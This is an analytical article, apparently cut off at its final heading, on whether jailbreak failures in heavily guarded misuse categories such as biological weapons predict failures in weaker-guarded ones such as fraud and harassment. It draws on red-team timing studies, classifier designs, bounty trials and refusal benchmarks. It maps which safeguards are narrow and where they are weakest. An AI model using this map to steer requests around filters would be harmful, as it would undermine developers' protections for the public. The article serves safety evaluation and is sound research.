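# Inferring common misuse failures from rare ones in AI red-teaming

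## What the inference claims and what "harder" means

Red-teaming is testing an AI model by trying to make it behave harmfully. The models here are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with fraud or a biological weapon. Many developers also add classifiers, separate AI systems that scan a conversation and block it if it looks dangerous. A failure occurs when a model gives the harmful help anyway. A jailbreak is an input designed to make the model answer a request it would normally refuse.

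In an early red-teaming exercise, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had 324 American crowdworkers try to get harmful responses from AI assistants in conversation. The workers made 38,961 attempts and mostly chose their own subjects. Newer tests tend to fix the subjects in advance. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) used eleven request categories, including violent crimes, hate, privacy and indiscriminate weapons, with 24 requests in each. They gave the requests to eight models, first plainly and then inside known jailbreaks, and the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The higher figure is an attack success rate, the share of red-team attempts that a human or automatic judge counts as producing a failure.

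Testers cannot cover every subject equally well, and the subjects that worry them most are ones that few ordinary users raise. They may therefore use results on the dangerous categories to predict the rest, inferring, for example, that a model that gave way on biological weapons will surely give way on fraud. In general form, the inference is that a model that failed on category A will also fail on category B. This general form is a reconstruction. Particular arguments in the literature depend on or oppose something like it, but nobody seems to have stated it as a rule and said when it holds. It appeals mostly because A seems "harder" or "rarer" than B, and those two words cover several different claims.

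### Four things that "harder or rarer" can mean

A category of misuse may be called "harder" than another because it is better guarded, meaning an attacker needs more effort to make the model fail. It may also be called harder because it is more severe, meaning more harm would follow if the model complied, or because it is rare in real use or in safety training, when a developer teaches the model what to refuse. Only how well a category is guarded bears directly on the inference.

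Safeguards are often stronger against more severe misuse, presumably because developers work hardest on what they fear most. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports, by subject, how many of the 520 harmful requests in the widely used *AdvBench* set stayed blocked under attack. The share was 67% for terrorist content and 60% for child endangerment, but only 12% for malicious software. Malicious software can shut down a hospital, so differences in harm alone can hardly explain so wide a gap. In the older experiment by Ganguli and colleagues, the order ran against severity: attempts to get advice on committing violence seemed to succeed more often than attempts to get offensive language. Those models are long out of date, but a single such case is enough to show that a ranking by severity cannot replace a ranking by difficulty.

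In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks in cybersecurity that illustrates the difference. The rating depends partly on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw at that time would have counted as serious. The same jailbreak today scores zero, even though the model behaves the same way, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

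How rarely people make a request doesn't show how well a model is guarded against it. Hardly anyone asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen or with some obscure customs fraud, but developers may guard heavily against the first and have no guard against the second because no one thought of it. How often people make a request does matter for estimating how many failures a deployed model will produce.

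Rarity in safety training, if anything, weakens the inference from rare failures to common ones. A model that has seen few examples of refusing a certain kind of request has had little chance to learn to refuse it, so that category may be easy to break. A failure there would reveal a gap in the training, but it would be weak evidence about fraud, on which the same model may have had thousands of examples. A topic that is rare in use also need not be rare in training, since a worried developer can write many training examples about nerve agents even if few users ever ask about them.

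### Which way the inference runs

"Hard" can also mean opposite things depending on the point of view. If an attacker needs days to get a model to answer a request, the request is hard for the attacker but easy for the model to refuse. It is therefore an easy item if the safety test is treated as an exam in refusing, and a hard one if the test is treated as a contest for attackers. Item response theory, a statistical method, estimates the difficulty of test items from the pattern of answers, but its estimates can't be interpreted until the analyst has chosen between these views. A request can also be hard because the model lacks the knowledge to answer it, so it complies but produces a useless answer. The terms "better guarded" and "less guarded" avoid this confusion.

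The inference runs from the better-guarded category to the less guarded one. Let *t*<sub>A</sub> be the hours of work an attacker needs to produce a failure in category A, *t*<sub>B</sub> the same for category B, and *h* the hours the attacker has. The model fails on a category when the hours needed are no more than *h*. If A is better guarded, then *t*<sub>B</sub> ≤ *t*<sub>A</sub>. A failure on A means that *t*<sub>A</sub> ≤ *h*, so *t*<sub>B</sub> ≤ *h* and the model fails on B too. A failure on B doesn't show whether the model fails on A, because *t*<sub>A</sub> could still be more than *h*.

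"Fails on A implies fails on B" is equivalent to its contrapositive, "holds on B implies holds on A". If the order is right and a tester spends three hours on harassment without success, three hours will not be enough for biological weapons either. Robustness therefore carries over only from the less-guarded category to the better-guarded one. Knowing that *t*<sub>A</sub> is greater than *h* puts no lower limit on *t*<sub>B</sub>, which could be ten minutes.

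In an invented example, model 1 takes 8 hours to break on biological weapons, 2 hours on fraud and half an hour on harassment. Model 2 takes 2 hours on biological weapons, 8 hours on fraud and half an hour on harassment. The attacker has 3 hours for each category.

| Category | Model 1: hours needed | Model 1: result | Model 2: hours needed | Model 2: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 8 | holds | 2 | fails |
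| Fraud | 2 | fails | 8 | holds |
| Harassment | 0.5 | fails | 0.5 | fails |

In Model 1, the failure on fraud correctly predicts the failure on harassment, but it would be a mistake to predict from it that biological weapons will fail too. It would be equally mistaken to test only biological weapons, see the model hold, and conclude that it is safe on fraud and harassment. An attacker with three hours breaks both of those, one with an hour breaks only harassment, and one with ten minutes breaks nothing, but the model holds on biological weapons in all three cases.

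Model 2 might be a bank's assistant whose developer built a special filter against fraud and gave less thought to pathogens. The attacker gets this model to help with biological weapons but not with fraud. Anyone who had learned the order of the categories from Model 1 would wrongly predict a failure on fraud. Inferring a failure on harassment from the failure on biological weapons still works, because biological weapons are still the harder category of the two.

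Real attacks do not take a fixed number of hours, and measured times vary with luck and skill, so a failure on A makes a failure on B likely at best. The contrapositive, that a system which holds on B probably holds on A, can be wrong even when the forward inference is good. Suppose 100 attackers try both categories and 90 break A. Of those 90, 81 also break B, as do all of the other 10. B is then slightly less guarded than A, and a failure on A predicts a failure on B nine times out of ten. Yet all 9 attackers who failed to break B did break A, so the contrapositive is wrong in every case where it applies. The example is extreme, but it shows that a tester who wants to argue from robustness on B to robustness on A has to check that inference separately.

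### Where people have drawn it, or refused to

The closest thing to a public dispute over the inference came in June 2026 and concerned Anthropic's model Fable 5. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model and apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks. The Commerce Department then barred all foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic cut off all public access.

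Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called the finding narrow. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed turned up a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic contrasted this with a universal jailbreak, which works on most requests within a stated scope, in this case a wide range of cyber tasks. It said no tester had found one. It argued that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a model that hundreds of millions of people use.

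On this account, officials drew a conclusion about the model's guards in general from one small failure. That would mean inferring upward from minor requests to dangerous ones, which the order of guards does not support. The officials' actual reasoning is unknown because their letter gave no details, according to Anthropic, which had a strong interest in making the failure look small. There is also a case for acting on weak evidence when the possible damage is large. CNAS says the jailbreak's severity is still in dispute. Anthropic has since put the model back into service and now wants developers and governments to agree on a common standard for such judgments.

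*ClearHarm* (Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, rejects the upward inference on the basis of tests. It contains 179 requests about biological, chemical, nuclear, conventional and cyber weapons, all chosen to have no innocent use. Many jailbreaks that look very effective on older test sets helped much less with these requests. The announcement gives no figures for this difference, so it supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

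The downward inference, from a well-guarded category to less-guarded ones, is the more defensible of the two, but published arguments for it are hard to find.

### What has to be true

For the downward inference to work in a given case, five conditions have to hold:

1. The tester knows which of the two categories is better guarded.
2. That order holds in the model under test, and not only in other models.
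3. The attack that worked on A carries over to B, or the attacker can find another one for B with no more effort.
4. "Failure" means the same thing in both categories.
5. The requests that represent the two categories are comparable: about equally direct, equally specific and equally clear in their harm.

The order of the categories can depend on whether anyone is attacking the model. Maple and colleagues found that models seldom gave unsafe answers to plain requests about indiscriminate weapons, but that this category and violent crimes showed the largest increases in unsafe answers under attack. They treat safety on plain requests and robustness to jailbreaks as "related but separate" properties, so ranking categories by how often models refuse plain requests is no substitute for ranking them by how much effort an attacker needs.

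The order also depends on which safeguards the developer chose to build, and the developer can change it with any release. Malicious software was weakly guarded in the *AdvBench* results, but Anthropic intends Fable 5's cyber classifiers to block every request to write, improve or spread it. The same classifiers do not cover fraud and scams unless malware or some other cyber element is involved. Anthropic says that separate classifiers block some of the subjects these classifiers leave out, and that it does not consider others harmful.

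An attack is most likely to carry over when the guards are nested. Suppose that only safety training protects the harassment category, while biological weapons have the same training and a classifier on top. An attack that gets through both layers has already beaten harassment's only guard, unless it relied on something specific to biology. If fraud has its own classifier, the guards are not nested, and breaking the biological classifier does not prove that the attack would break the fraud one. Attacks can also reduce unsafe answers. Three of the five larger models that Maple and colleagues tested gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests. One of several explanations they offer is that these models refuse because they recognise the jailbreak, whatever the request inside it. Against such a model, an attack that worked on a well-guarded category might do worse on a weakly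 guarded one than a plain request would.

People often disagree about what counts as a failure, even within one test. Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers rate how successful a sample of 1,000 attacks had been. Agreement between reviewers, on a measure where 1 is perfect, was 0.32 with a five-point scale and at most 0.55 with a yes-or-no rating. Ganguli and colleagues were also unsure whether their crowdworkers knew enough about chemistry or weaponry to tell working instructions from useless ones, a doubt that mostly affects the severe categories. Disagreement about what counts as a failure was also central to the Fable 5 affair. Willison (2026) quotes Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic had shown the report on the jailbreak. In her view, nobody had bypassed the guards, and the work was only the code repair and testing that defenders do every day. If she is right, the report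 did not document a failure, so it can't be used to infer other failures.

Automatic judges bring errors of their own. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the arithmetic. If the true failure rate is *α*, the rate a judge will report on average is

TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*),

where TPR is the share of real failures that the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. In their example two models both fail exactly half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. It still reports 60% for one and 46% for the other, because its mistakes lean in different directions. They were comparing models, but nothing in the formula prevents the same distortion between two categories, for instance if a judge is jumpy about anything that mentions a virus.

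Badly matched requests cause a similar problem. An earlier study reported success rates above 80% on two OpenAI models for requests about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests behind that figure and found one whose answer would clearly break OpenAI's rules, seven borderline cases and two that were plainly harmless. Hollinsworth and colleagues say that older test sets contain many requests for information that also has legitimate uses, which makes some attacks look more effective than they are. Such errors make the downward inference look more reliable than it is. If the requests for category B are so mild that a model answers nearly all of them, B will "fail" whether or not A does.

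### Showing that a failure can happen and showing how often

All of this concerns what an attacker can bring about. A single success is almost no evidence of how often that happens. Chouldechova and colleagues note that red-teaming often serves as an "existence proof", which finds an example of bad behaviour without anyone claiming to have measured anything. One harmful answer is enough for that purpose, whether the tester got it on the first attempt or the five-hundredth.

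The two are easy to confuse because an attack success rate looks like a frequency but may not be one. Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and an answer the next. Let *p* be the elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer to a given prompt shows the failure. If the tester samples *K* independent answers, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>. When *p* is 1% and *K* is 392, that chance is 98%.

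The number 392 comes from a real comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticize. The published success rates were 89% for an attack method that used the best of 392 answers per request and 31% for one that used a single answer. The researchers also tested Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model from Meta, without a jailbreak. They sampled 50 answers to each of 160 plain requests and counted a request as a success if any answer succeeded, which gave a rate of 83%. The study that supplied the requests had reported 31% for the same model with one answer each.

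The same effect can reverse the ranking of safeguards across categories. Suppose a prompt about biological weapons works 1% of the time and a prompt about fraud works 20% of the time. A team worried about weapons samples 392 answers to each weapons prompt and one answer to each fraud prompt. It will report that 98% of the weapons prompts worked at least once, compared with about 20% of the fraud prompts, although the fraud safeguard is twenty times as likely to fail on any one answer.

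The relevant probability depends on the attacker. For someone who can keep trying after dozens of refusals without being banned, it is the chance of at least one success. For someone who asks once and gives up, it is *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. A red-teamer who got help with biological weapons on the four-hundredth attempt may be justified in concluding that the model can be made to help with fraud too, but would still not know whether a single request for help with fraud succeeds one time in five or one time in five thousand.

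## Biological misuse compared with less guarded categories

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has measured how long it takes to jailbreak the same model for different categories of misuse. Its red team needed about 5 hours to jailbreak one unnamed model for a narrow set of biological misuse requests, and about 10 minutes for other harmful categories. Xander Davies, who leads the team, reported this result in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published in December 2025.

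Both figures are the time taken to find a universal jailbreak, so a single toxic remark would not have counted. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which seems to describe the same comparison, requires a jailbreak to produce answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. The team applied that standard to both categories, so a stricter definition of failure for biology can't explain the gap.

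In the earlier notation, *t*<sub>A</sub> is 5 hours and *t*<sub>B</sub> is 10 minutes. Anyone who breaks this model's biology safeguards should therefore expect its other safeguards to fail too, because biology takes about thirty times as long. Robustness on biology is much weaker evidence of robustness elsewhere. A team that attacked biology for four hours, gave up and called the model safe would have missed failures that take ten minutes to produce. Davies thinks this explains why a new model often looks very robust in its system card, the safety report a developer publishes with it, but people on Twitter are soon posting its toxic output.

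Evidence from one model can refute a general rule but only weakly support one. Davies gave a single figure for all the "other harmful categories", so it is unclear whether fraud and harassment each took ten minutes or whether the figure describes only the easiest category. Some category in that group could be strongly guarded. He also didn't say whether the biology jailbreak worked on the other requests, but that matters little here because a separate attack on them took only ten minutes.

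The attackers were specialists, and Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric" because it depends on who is attacking and what they already know. Someone who knows an attack can break a safeguard in minutes when a newcomer would need a week, and a novice who copies the attack from the internet can also save that time. Automation will make expert hours even harder to interpret. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks, even against the best-defended systems. Still, a thirtyfold gap leaves room for error. Biology would still take longer if the true figures were 100 minutes for biology and 30 minutes for the rest.

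### Why biology pulled ahead

The UK AI Security Institute also compared two models released six months apart, this time on biological misuse alone. Its team broke the first model's safeguards in 10 minutes with a publicly known attack. The second model took more than 7 hours, about 40 times the effort, and required a new universal jailbreak. The Institute says a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack. Still, its team has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

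Davies credits the improvement to targeted investment by developers. He has not seen evidence that the main cause is smarter models understanding harmful requests well enough to refuse them reliably, as some people expected when he started in the field. His data come from a public competition that the Institute ran with the security company Gray Swan, in which people attacked many models. Differences in scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

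That correlation is only indirect evidence about biology, since the attacks covered a range of harmful requests and Davies calls GPQA a flawed measure. It also can't show that investment had any effect, because investment wasn't plotted. The gap between categories is better evidence. If greater intelligence had made the model robust, it should also have helped with fraud and harassment, yet the model resisted attacks for 5 hours on biology and only 10 minutes elsewhere. Something specific to biology must account for most of the difference.

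The UK AI Security Institute gives two reasons for such gaps. Developers build some safeguards, such as extra monitoring models, against only one category of request. Categories with few legitimate uses are also easier to guard, because a strict filter gets in the way of fewer honest users. Far more people have a good reason to ask how a phishing email works than how to make a pathogen more dangerous.

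If investment explains the order, the order will differ between developers. In the Institute's tests of recent models, eliciting biological misuse took about 30 minutes on one developer's model and about 5 hours on another's. On the less protected model, biology may be hardly better guarded than other categories. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, the order may disappear, because an attacker can easily remove the trained refusals and switch off any separate filter. Failure in one category does then predict failure in the others, but only because the attacker can disable the safeguards in all of them.

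Safeguard coverage is uneven within biology too. The UK AI Security Institute found that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak, even in categories that were otherwise well defended. This limits the inference from biology to less guarded categories in practice. A universal jailbreak for biology shows that an attacker can get past the category's safeguards in general, but one answered request may show only a gap in them, which is poor evidence about how a model handles fraud.

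### How a filter comes to guard one domain

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how the company builds filters of this kind. The process starts with a "constitution", a written list of the content the filter should block and the content it should allow. A language model without safety training then writes requests on every item in the list, together with harmful and harmless answers. Software translates and rephrases these examples and combines them with known jailbreaks, so that the filter is trained on many versions of each one.

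Anthropic trains two classifiers on the results. One checks what the user sends. The other estimates, after each token the model produces, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the answer stops.

Such a filter can be narrow. One version covers only chemical weapons. Its list of permitted content includes school chemistry and cooking, but also many harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as those about phishing scams, counterfeit money, ransomware and planning a school shooting. Anthropic's developers deliberately trained the filter to ignore these requests, though the model may still refuse them because of its ordinary safety training.

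Without a good list of harmless content, a filter blocks too many innocent users. With one, the chemical weapons filter raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, though the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Extending the filter to fraud would require thousands of awkward judgements about marketing emails and debt collection.

Sharma and colleagues tested the same filter on automated jailbreak attempts, including attacks that its training had not covered. Safety training alone blocked 14% of the attempts, and the system with filters blocked over 95%. The test included only attempts that had worked on an unguarded model, so the 14% figure applies to strong attacks, not everyday misuse. The figure also comes from chemistry, and safety training may do better or worse on fraud. But if only the shared safety training protects another category,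 one would expect a gap roughly like the one between 10 minutes and 5 hours.

Such a system guards against chemical weapons misuse with safety training and additional safeguards, so a failure there is good evidence that any category guarded only by the safety training is also vulnerable.

### The bounty trial

Before the chemical weapons version, Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by offering money to people who could break it. They worked with HackerOne, a company that runs such programs, and invited 405 of 800 applicants. About 183 actively took part. The testers received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and looked for a universal jailbreak that would get the model to answer all of them. Anthropic paid up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions it covered, and $95,000 in total.

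The rules favoured the attackers in some ways. Anthropic described the system's design to them, and for most of the programme they could see which answers had passed and try again. An answer passed if it scored at least half the average for an unguarded model's answers. Language models wrote and applied the marking scheme.

Anthropic estimates from usage logs that the testers spent about 4,700 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of roughly 3,200 to 7,400. They submitted 113 reports. Nine passed on more than six of the ten questions, but none passed on all ten. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed on more than five questions, and the best tester's reports together passed on only six.

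This was a strong result, but the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, and a filter that refuses that much ought to be hard to get past. The trial also provided no evidence that the model was robust on fraud or harassment, because all ten questions came from the filter's own domain.

The ten questions varied a good deal in difficulty. Attackers got past the safeguards on the hardest question in only 4 reports, and on the easiest in more than 30. If Anthropic had tested only one question, its choice could have changed the apparent strength of the safeguards more than sevenfold. Sharma and colleagues sensibly recommend questions that a real attacker would need answered, but this makes it harder to compare the results with those for a category like harassment, where almost any question will do.

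One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced it to a software error that sent users up to 128 more tokens, or word fragments, after the filter had flagged an answer. The filter had worked, but the model had already started to answer, so its safety training had failed. That failure is informative about other categories because safety training may be the main defence for many kinds of request.

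### The successors

In later tests, attackers did find universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's filters. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions, again with paid testers, this time using eight questions about the same four kinds of weapon. The first version, called the "previous generation", has the two-filter design of the earlier trial but with thresholds that let far more ordinary traffic through, so it is not the prototype that had withstood the bounty. The second, an "exchange classifier", reads the answer together with the request. The third passes everything through a lightweight classifier and sends only suspicious exchanges to a better one. The fourth, the production version, replaces that lightweight classifier with a probe that reads the model's internal activity.

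A jailbreak counted as high-risk if, for more than five of the eight questions, it got answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per thousand attempts | Jailbreaks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 |
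| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 |

Testers reported that the four universal jailbreaks against the previous generation took an average of 27 hours each. The one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Nobody in the programme found one against the two-stage cascade, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort. The production system went through about 1,700 hours of testing and refused only 0.05% of real traffic.

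The trend is encouraging, but the counts at the bottom of the table are very small. If testers had found a second high-risk jailbreak in the production system, its rate would have been 0.010 per thousand, worse than the rates for the two versions before it. The comparison with the previous generation, which had 13 such jailbreaks, is more reliable.

All of this progress was on weapons. Cunningham and colleagues trained the filters on a constitution about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and tested them only on that subject. If safeguards against fraud and harassment did not improve, each improvement to the weapons safeguards widened the gap in protection. The wider gap would make a failure on weapons stronger evidence that the other safeguards would fail, and a success even weaker evidence that they would hold.

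OpenAI also has a narrow design. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of a two-tier system in which a fast classifier first decides whether the content is related to biology. If it is, the system runs a second check that takes more compute. A request about identity theft would presumably never reach the second tier.

### Biology and cyber in 2026

In the 2025 comparison, biology was far better guarded than any other category. By the spring of 2026, at least some developers also had serious safeguards against cyber misuse. The news site The Decoder reports that the Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acts over several steps. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports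 that it took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, probably in the same test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the Institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

The six-hour figure for cyber on GPT-5.5 is close to the 2025 times for biology. This doesn't show that cyber is as well guarded as biology, since the models differ and neither account gives a time for biology on GPT-5.5. The Institute does not seem to have published a newer comparison of categories on a single model. The result does show that we can no longer safely assume every category except biology is weakly guarded. A tester who breaks the biology filter on a 2026 model has good reason to expect the model to fail on harassment too, but less reason to expect it to fail on cyber, which may have its own filter.

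OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) treats the model as having "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and OpenAI adds safeguards for that reason. Skill at writing insults doesn't count toward either rating, so this process adds no safeguards against harassment, however many people ask the model to produce it.

Anthropic also adjusts its safeguards to each model's capabilities. In June 2026, it gave Claude Sonnet 5 cyber safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.7 and 4.8, two earlier models, because Sonnet 5 was much less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5, the company's strongest model in that field. The next month, it gave Claude Opus 5 the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Opus 4.8, and the same cyber safeguards as Fable 5 except for a looser rule on vulnerabilities in source code. The safeguards for the two categories can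 therefore change separately from one release to the next.

That loosening may have been substantial. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi notes that safety classifiers triggered 5% of the time on a test called FrontierBench, compared with 42%, with little change in measured robustness. He adds that users can apply for an exemption from some cyber restrictions. Cyber may therefore be one of the less guarded categories for verified security professionals, though it is one of the better guarded for everyone else.

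OpenAI says it put more work into the safety training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, so not all recent investment has gone into filters for one subject. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) also reports high refusal rates on attacks concerning biology, violence and cyber, with the production filters switched off. Half of those attacks came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used in training. OpenAI's safety overview adds that Astra acts more safely when asked to carry out fraud or help plan a violent attack.

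If this kind of training carries over from one subject to another, it could narrow the gap by strengthening weakly defended categories. The evidence so far comes from OpenAI itself, and the comparison with older models favors Astra because the attackers designed their prompts to beat those models. The tests also leave out the filters, which provide most of the special protection for biology and cyber, so a category could do well in this part of the system card and still be by far the easiest to break in the finished product.

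Differences between developers remain as large as differences between categories. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs varied more than a hundredfold. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, with no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were both jailbroken. These dollar figures can't be compared directly with estimates in hours, but they show that testers can't use a biology failure in one company's model to predict fraud failures in another's.

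Safeguards can also produce an outcome between a refusal and a failure. When the cyber classifiers on Fable 5 detect a cyber task, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. As a result, Anthropic says, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on such tasks. A user who gets a harmful answer this way has been helped by a weaker model than the one under test. Whether that counts as a failure of Fable 5 depends on whether the tester is counting harmful answers or measuring how much the new model adds.

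### When a counted failure is not much help

A harassing message does harm as soon as someone sends it. A user who wants a chemical or biological weapon needs many correct answers, and a novice can't easily tell whether an answer is correct. A model can therefore comply with a request in an expert domain without giving useful help, which happens much less often when the request is for an insult.

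The bounty trial shows how this affects the count. For one question about a toxin, the marking scheme had 12 points. Unguarded models scored 9.2 on average, so 5 points were enough to pass. Sharma and colleagues print two passing answers, which scored 5 and 8, next to an unguarded answer that scored 10. They judged both less useful than the unguarded one because they covered related material but lacked the detail and context someone would need to act on them. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that verdict, but many other high-scoring reports had the same weakness, and readers can check part of the claim against the printed examples.

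The count can also err in the other direction. When Sharma and colleagues gave a sample of the testers' prompts to a model with no safety training, only about 16% produced an answer that passed, so most would have counted as failed attacks even with no guard in place. They suspect that many of the prompts had drifted from the original question. With safety training the figure was 14%, and with both filters it was 0.5%. A low success rate in an expert domain therefore partly measures how hard it is to write a prompt that gets past the guard and still gets a relevant answer.

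Some jailbreaks also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on the hardest part of GPQA with two attacks that could get past the older filters. Its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. GPQA questions have four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%. A would-be weapon maker who relied on the first attack would get advice only slightly better than chance on difficult science, but someone who wanted a cruel message about a classmate would hardly notice the drop in capability.

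A simple model in the appendix to *Constitutional Classifiers* shows why small losses of quality matter so much in one kind of misuse and so little in another. Sharma and colleagues imagine a process with *N* steps, all of which must succeed. Each step works 95% of the time with full detail from the model and 50% of the time with half the detail. On the basis of their most successful tester, they assume that an attacker facing the filters gets full detail on 60% of the steps and half the detail on the rest. The chance of getting through one step is then

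0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77.

In this model, filters that lower the chance of success at each step from 95% to 77% have only a modest effect on a single-step harm but almost always stop a 50-step process. The chance of completing all 50 steps falls from 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 8%, to 0.77<sup>50</sup>, or about two in a million. Sharma and colleagues, who ran the model as a simulation, put the reduction at about five orders of magnitude. They stress that the model is only an illustration, and real attackers can go back and correct a bad step.

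The UK AI Security Institute's comparison of two models six months apart measured the time to find an attack with a high rate of compliance. The Institute warns that compliance may not indicate risk, because it doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. Getting useful help with biology may therefore take longer than the 10 minutes or 7 hours measured. The comparison between categories required near-normal accuracy, so it is a better measure of real help, though even accurate information can be too difficult for a novice to use.

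Simple categories have counting errors too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports the share of safe answers to a set of difficult conversations, with no added filters. The score for hate was 0.868, down from 0.943 for the previous model. OpenAI found that the drop came from requests to translate text containing hateful material. Its rules allow such translations, but the grader had counted them as failures.

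What a biology response counted as a failure implies about less guarded categories depends on how it happened. If the model gave a full and accurate answer, the attack bypassed the safeguards without impairing the model's abilities, and it will probably do the same in a less guarded category. If the attack bypassed the safeguards but left the model confused, it will probably still work for harassment, which requires little skill, but might not for a complicated fraud. If the answer only scored points on a grading rubric, the safeguards may not have failed, and the tester has learned nothing about fraud or harassment. The attack success rate is the same in all three cases, so someone who knows the subject has to read the answers.

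## How refusal varies by category in recent models

The UK AI Security Institute timed biology separately but gave one figure, ten minutes, for all other harmful categories. A tester who breaks a model on fraud and wants to know about harassment needs to know how those categories rank too. Results from 2026 suggest that models share only parts of a ranking, so one worked out on one model may not fully apply to another.

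### Plain requests

In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and the Qwen family. Four of the 16 were reasoning modes of other models tested. Most of the requests came from SORRY-Bench, a test set of requests that models should refuse, and 68 came from a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, sorted the requests into 14 categories of 10 to 25 each.

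The models declined 95% of requests about violent crimes and 92% of those about sex-related crimes, but only 47% of requests for specialised advice. GPT-5.5 judged whether each answer delivered what the user had asked for. On 100 answers that two people had also labelled, it matched their agreed verdict 95 times.

Specialised advice means financial, medical and legal advice. People often have good reason to want it, so a model that answers may be behaving correctly, and the 47% doesn't necessarily indicate a weak safeguard. The order of the other categories doesn't follow severity either. Intellectual property came fifth of the 14 categories, ahead of child sexual exploitation (ninth) and indiscriminate weapons (tenth).

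Individual models depart from that average order, as a few of the results show.

| Share of requests declined | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% | 85% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 100% | 89% | 50% | 75% | 67% |
| Elections | 50% | 100% | 90% | 50% | 60% |
| Defamation | 42% | 92% | 92% | 17% | 42% |
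| Specialised advice | 20% | 50% | 60% | 40% | 80% |

All 16 models declined at least 85% of the requests about violent crimes, so that part of the order looks stable. The middle of the order looks unstable. GPT-4o declined every weapons request and fewer than half of the defamation requests, while Opus 4.6 declined half of the weapons requests and nearly all of the defamation requests.

The Opus 4.6 figure needs a correction, though, because Li and colleagues left out requests that a provider's filter blocked before the model could answer. Anthropic blocked six of the 200 requests for Opus 4.6, and they don't say which. If all six were about weapons, the model would have declined two of the remaining four, and Anthropic's whole system would have stopped eight of the ten weapons requests. With so few requests, 80% on weapons and 92% on defamation are too close to rank. The same omission probably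 makes Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 look weaker than they were, because Google and xAI each blocked 19 requests.

Some of the requests are also ambiguous. One in the weapons category is about releasing gases into the air, and a model could reasonably read it as a sign of distress. These rates are for plain requests, and Maple and colleagues showed that the order of the categories can change under attack.

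### Three Claude models under attack

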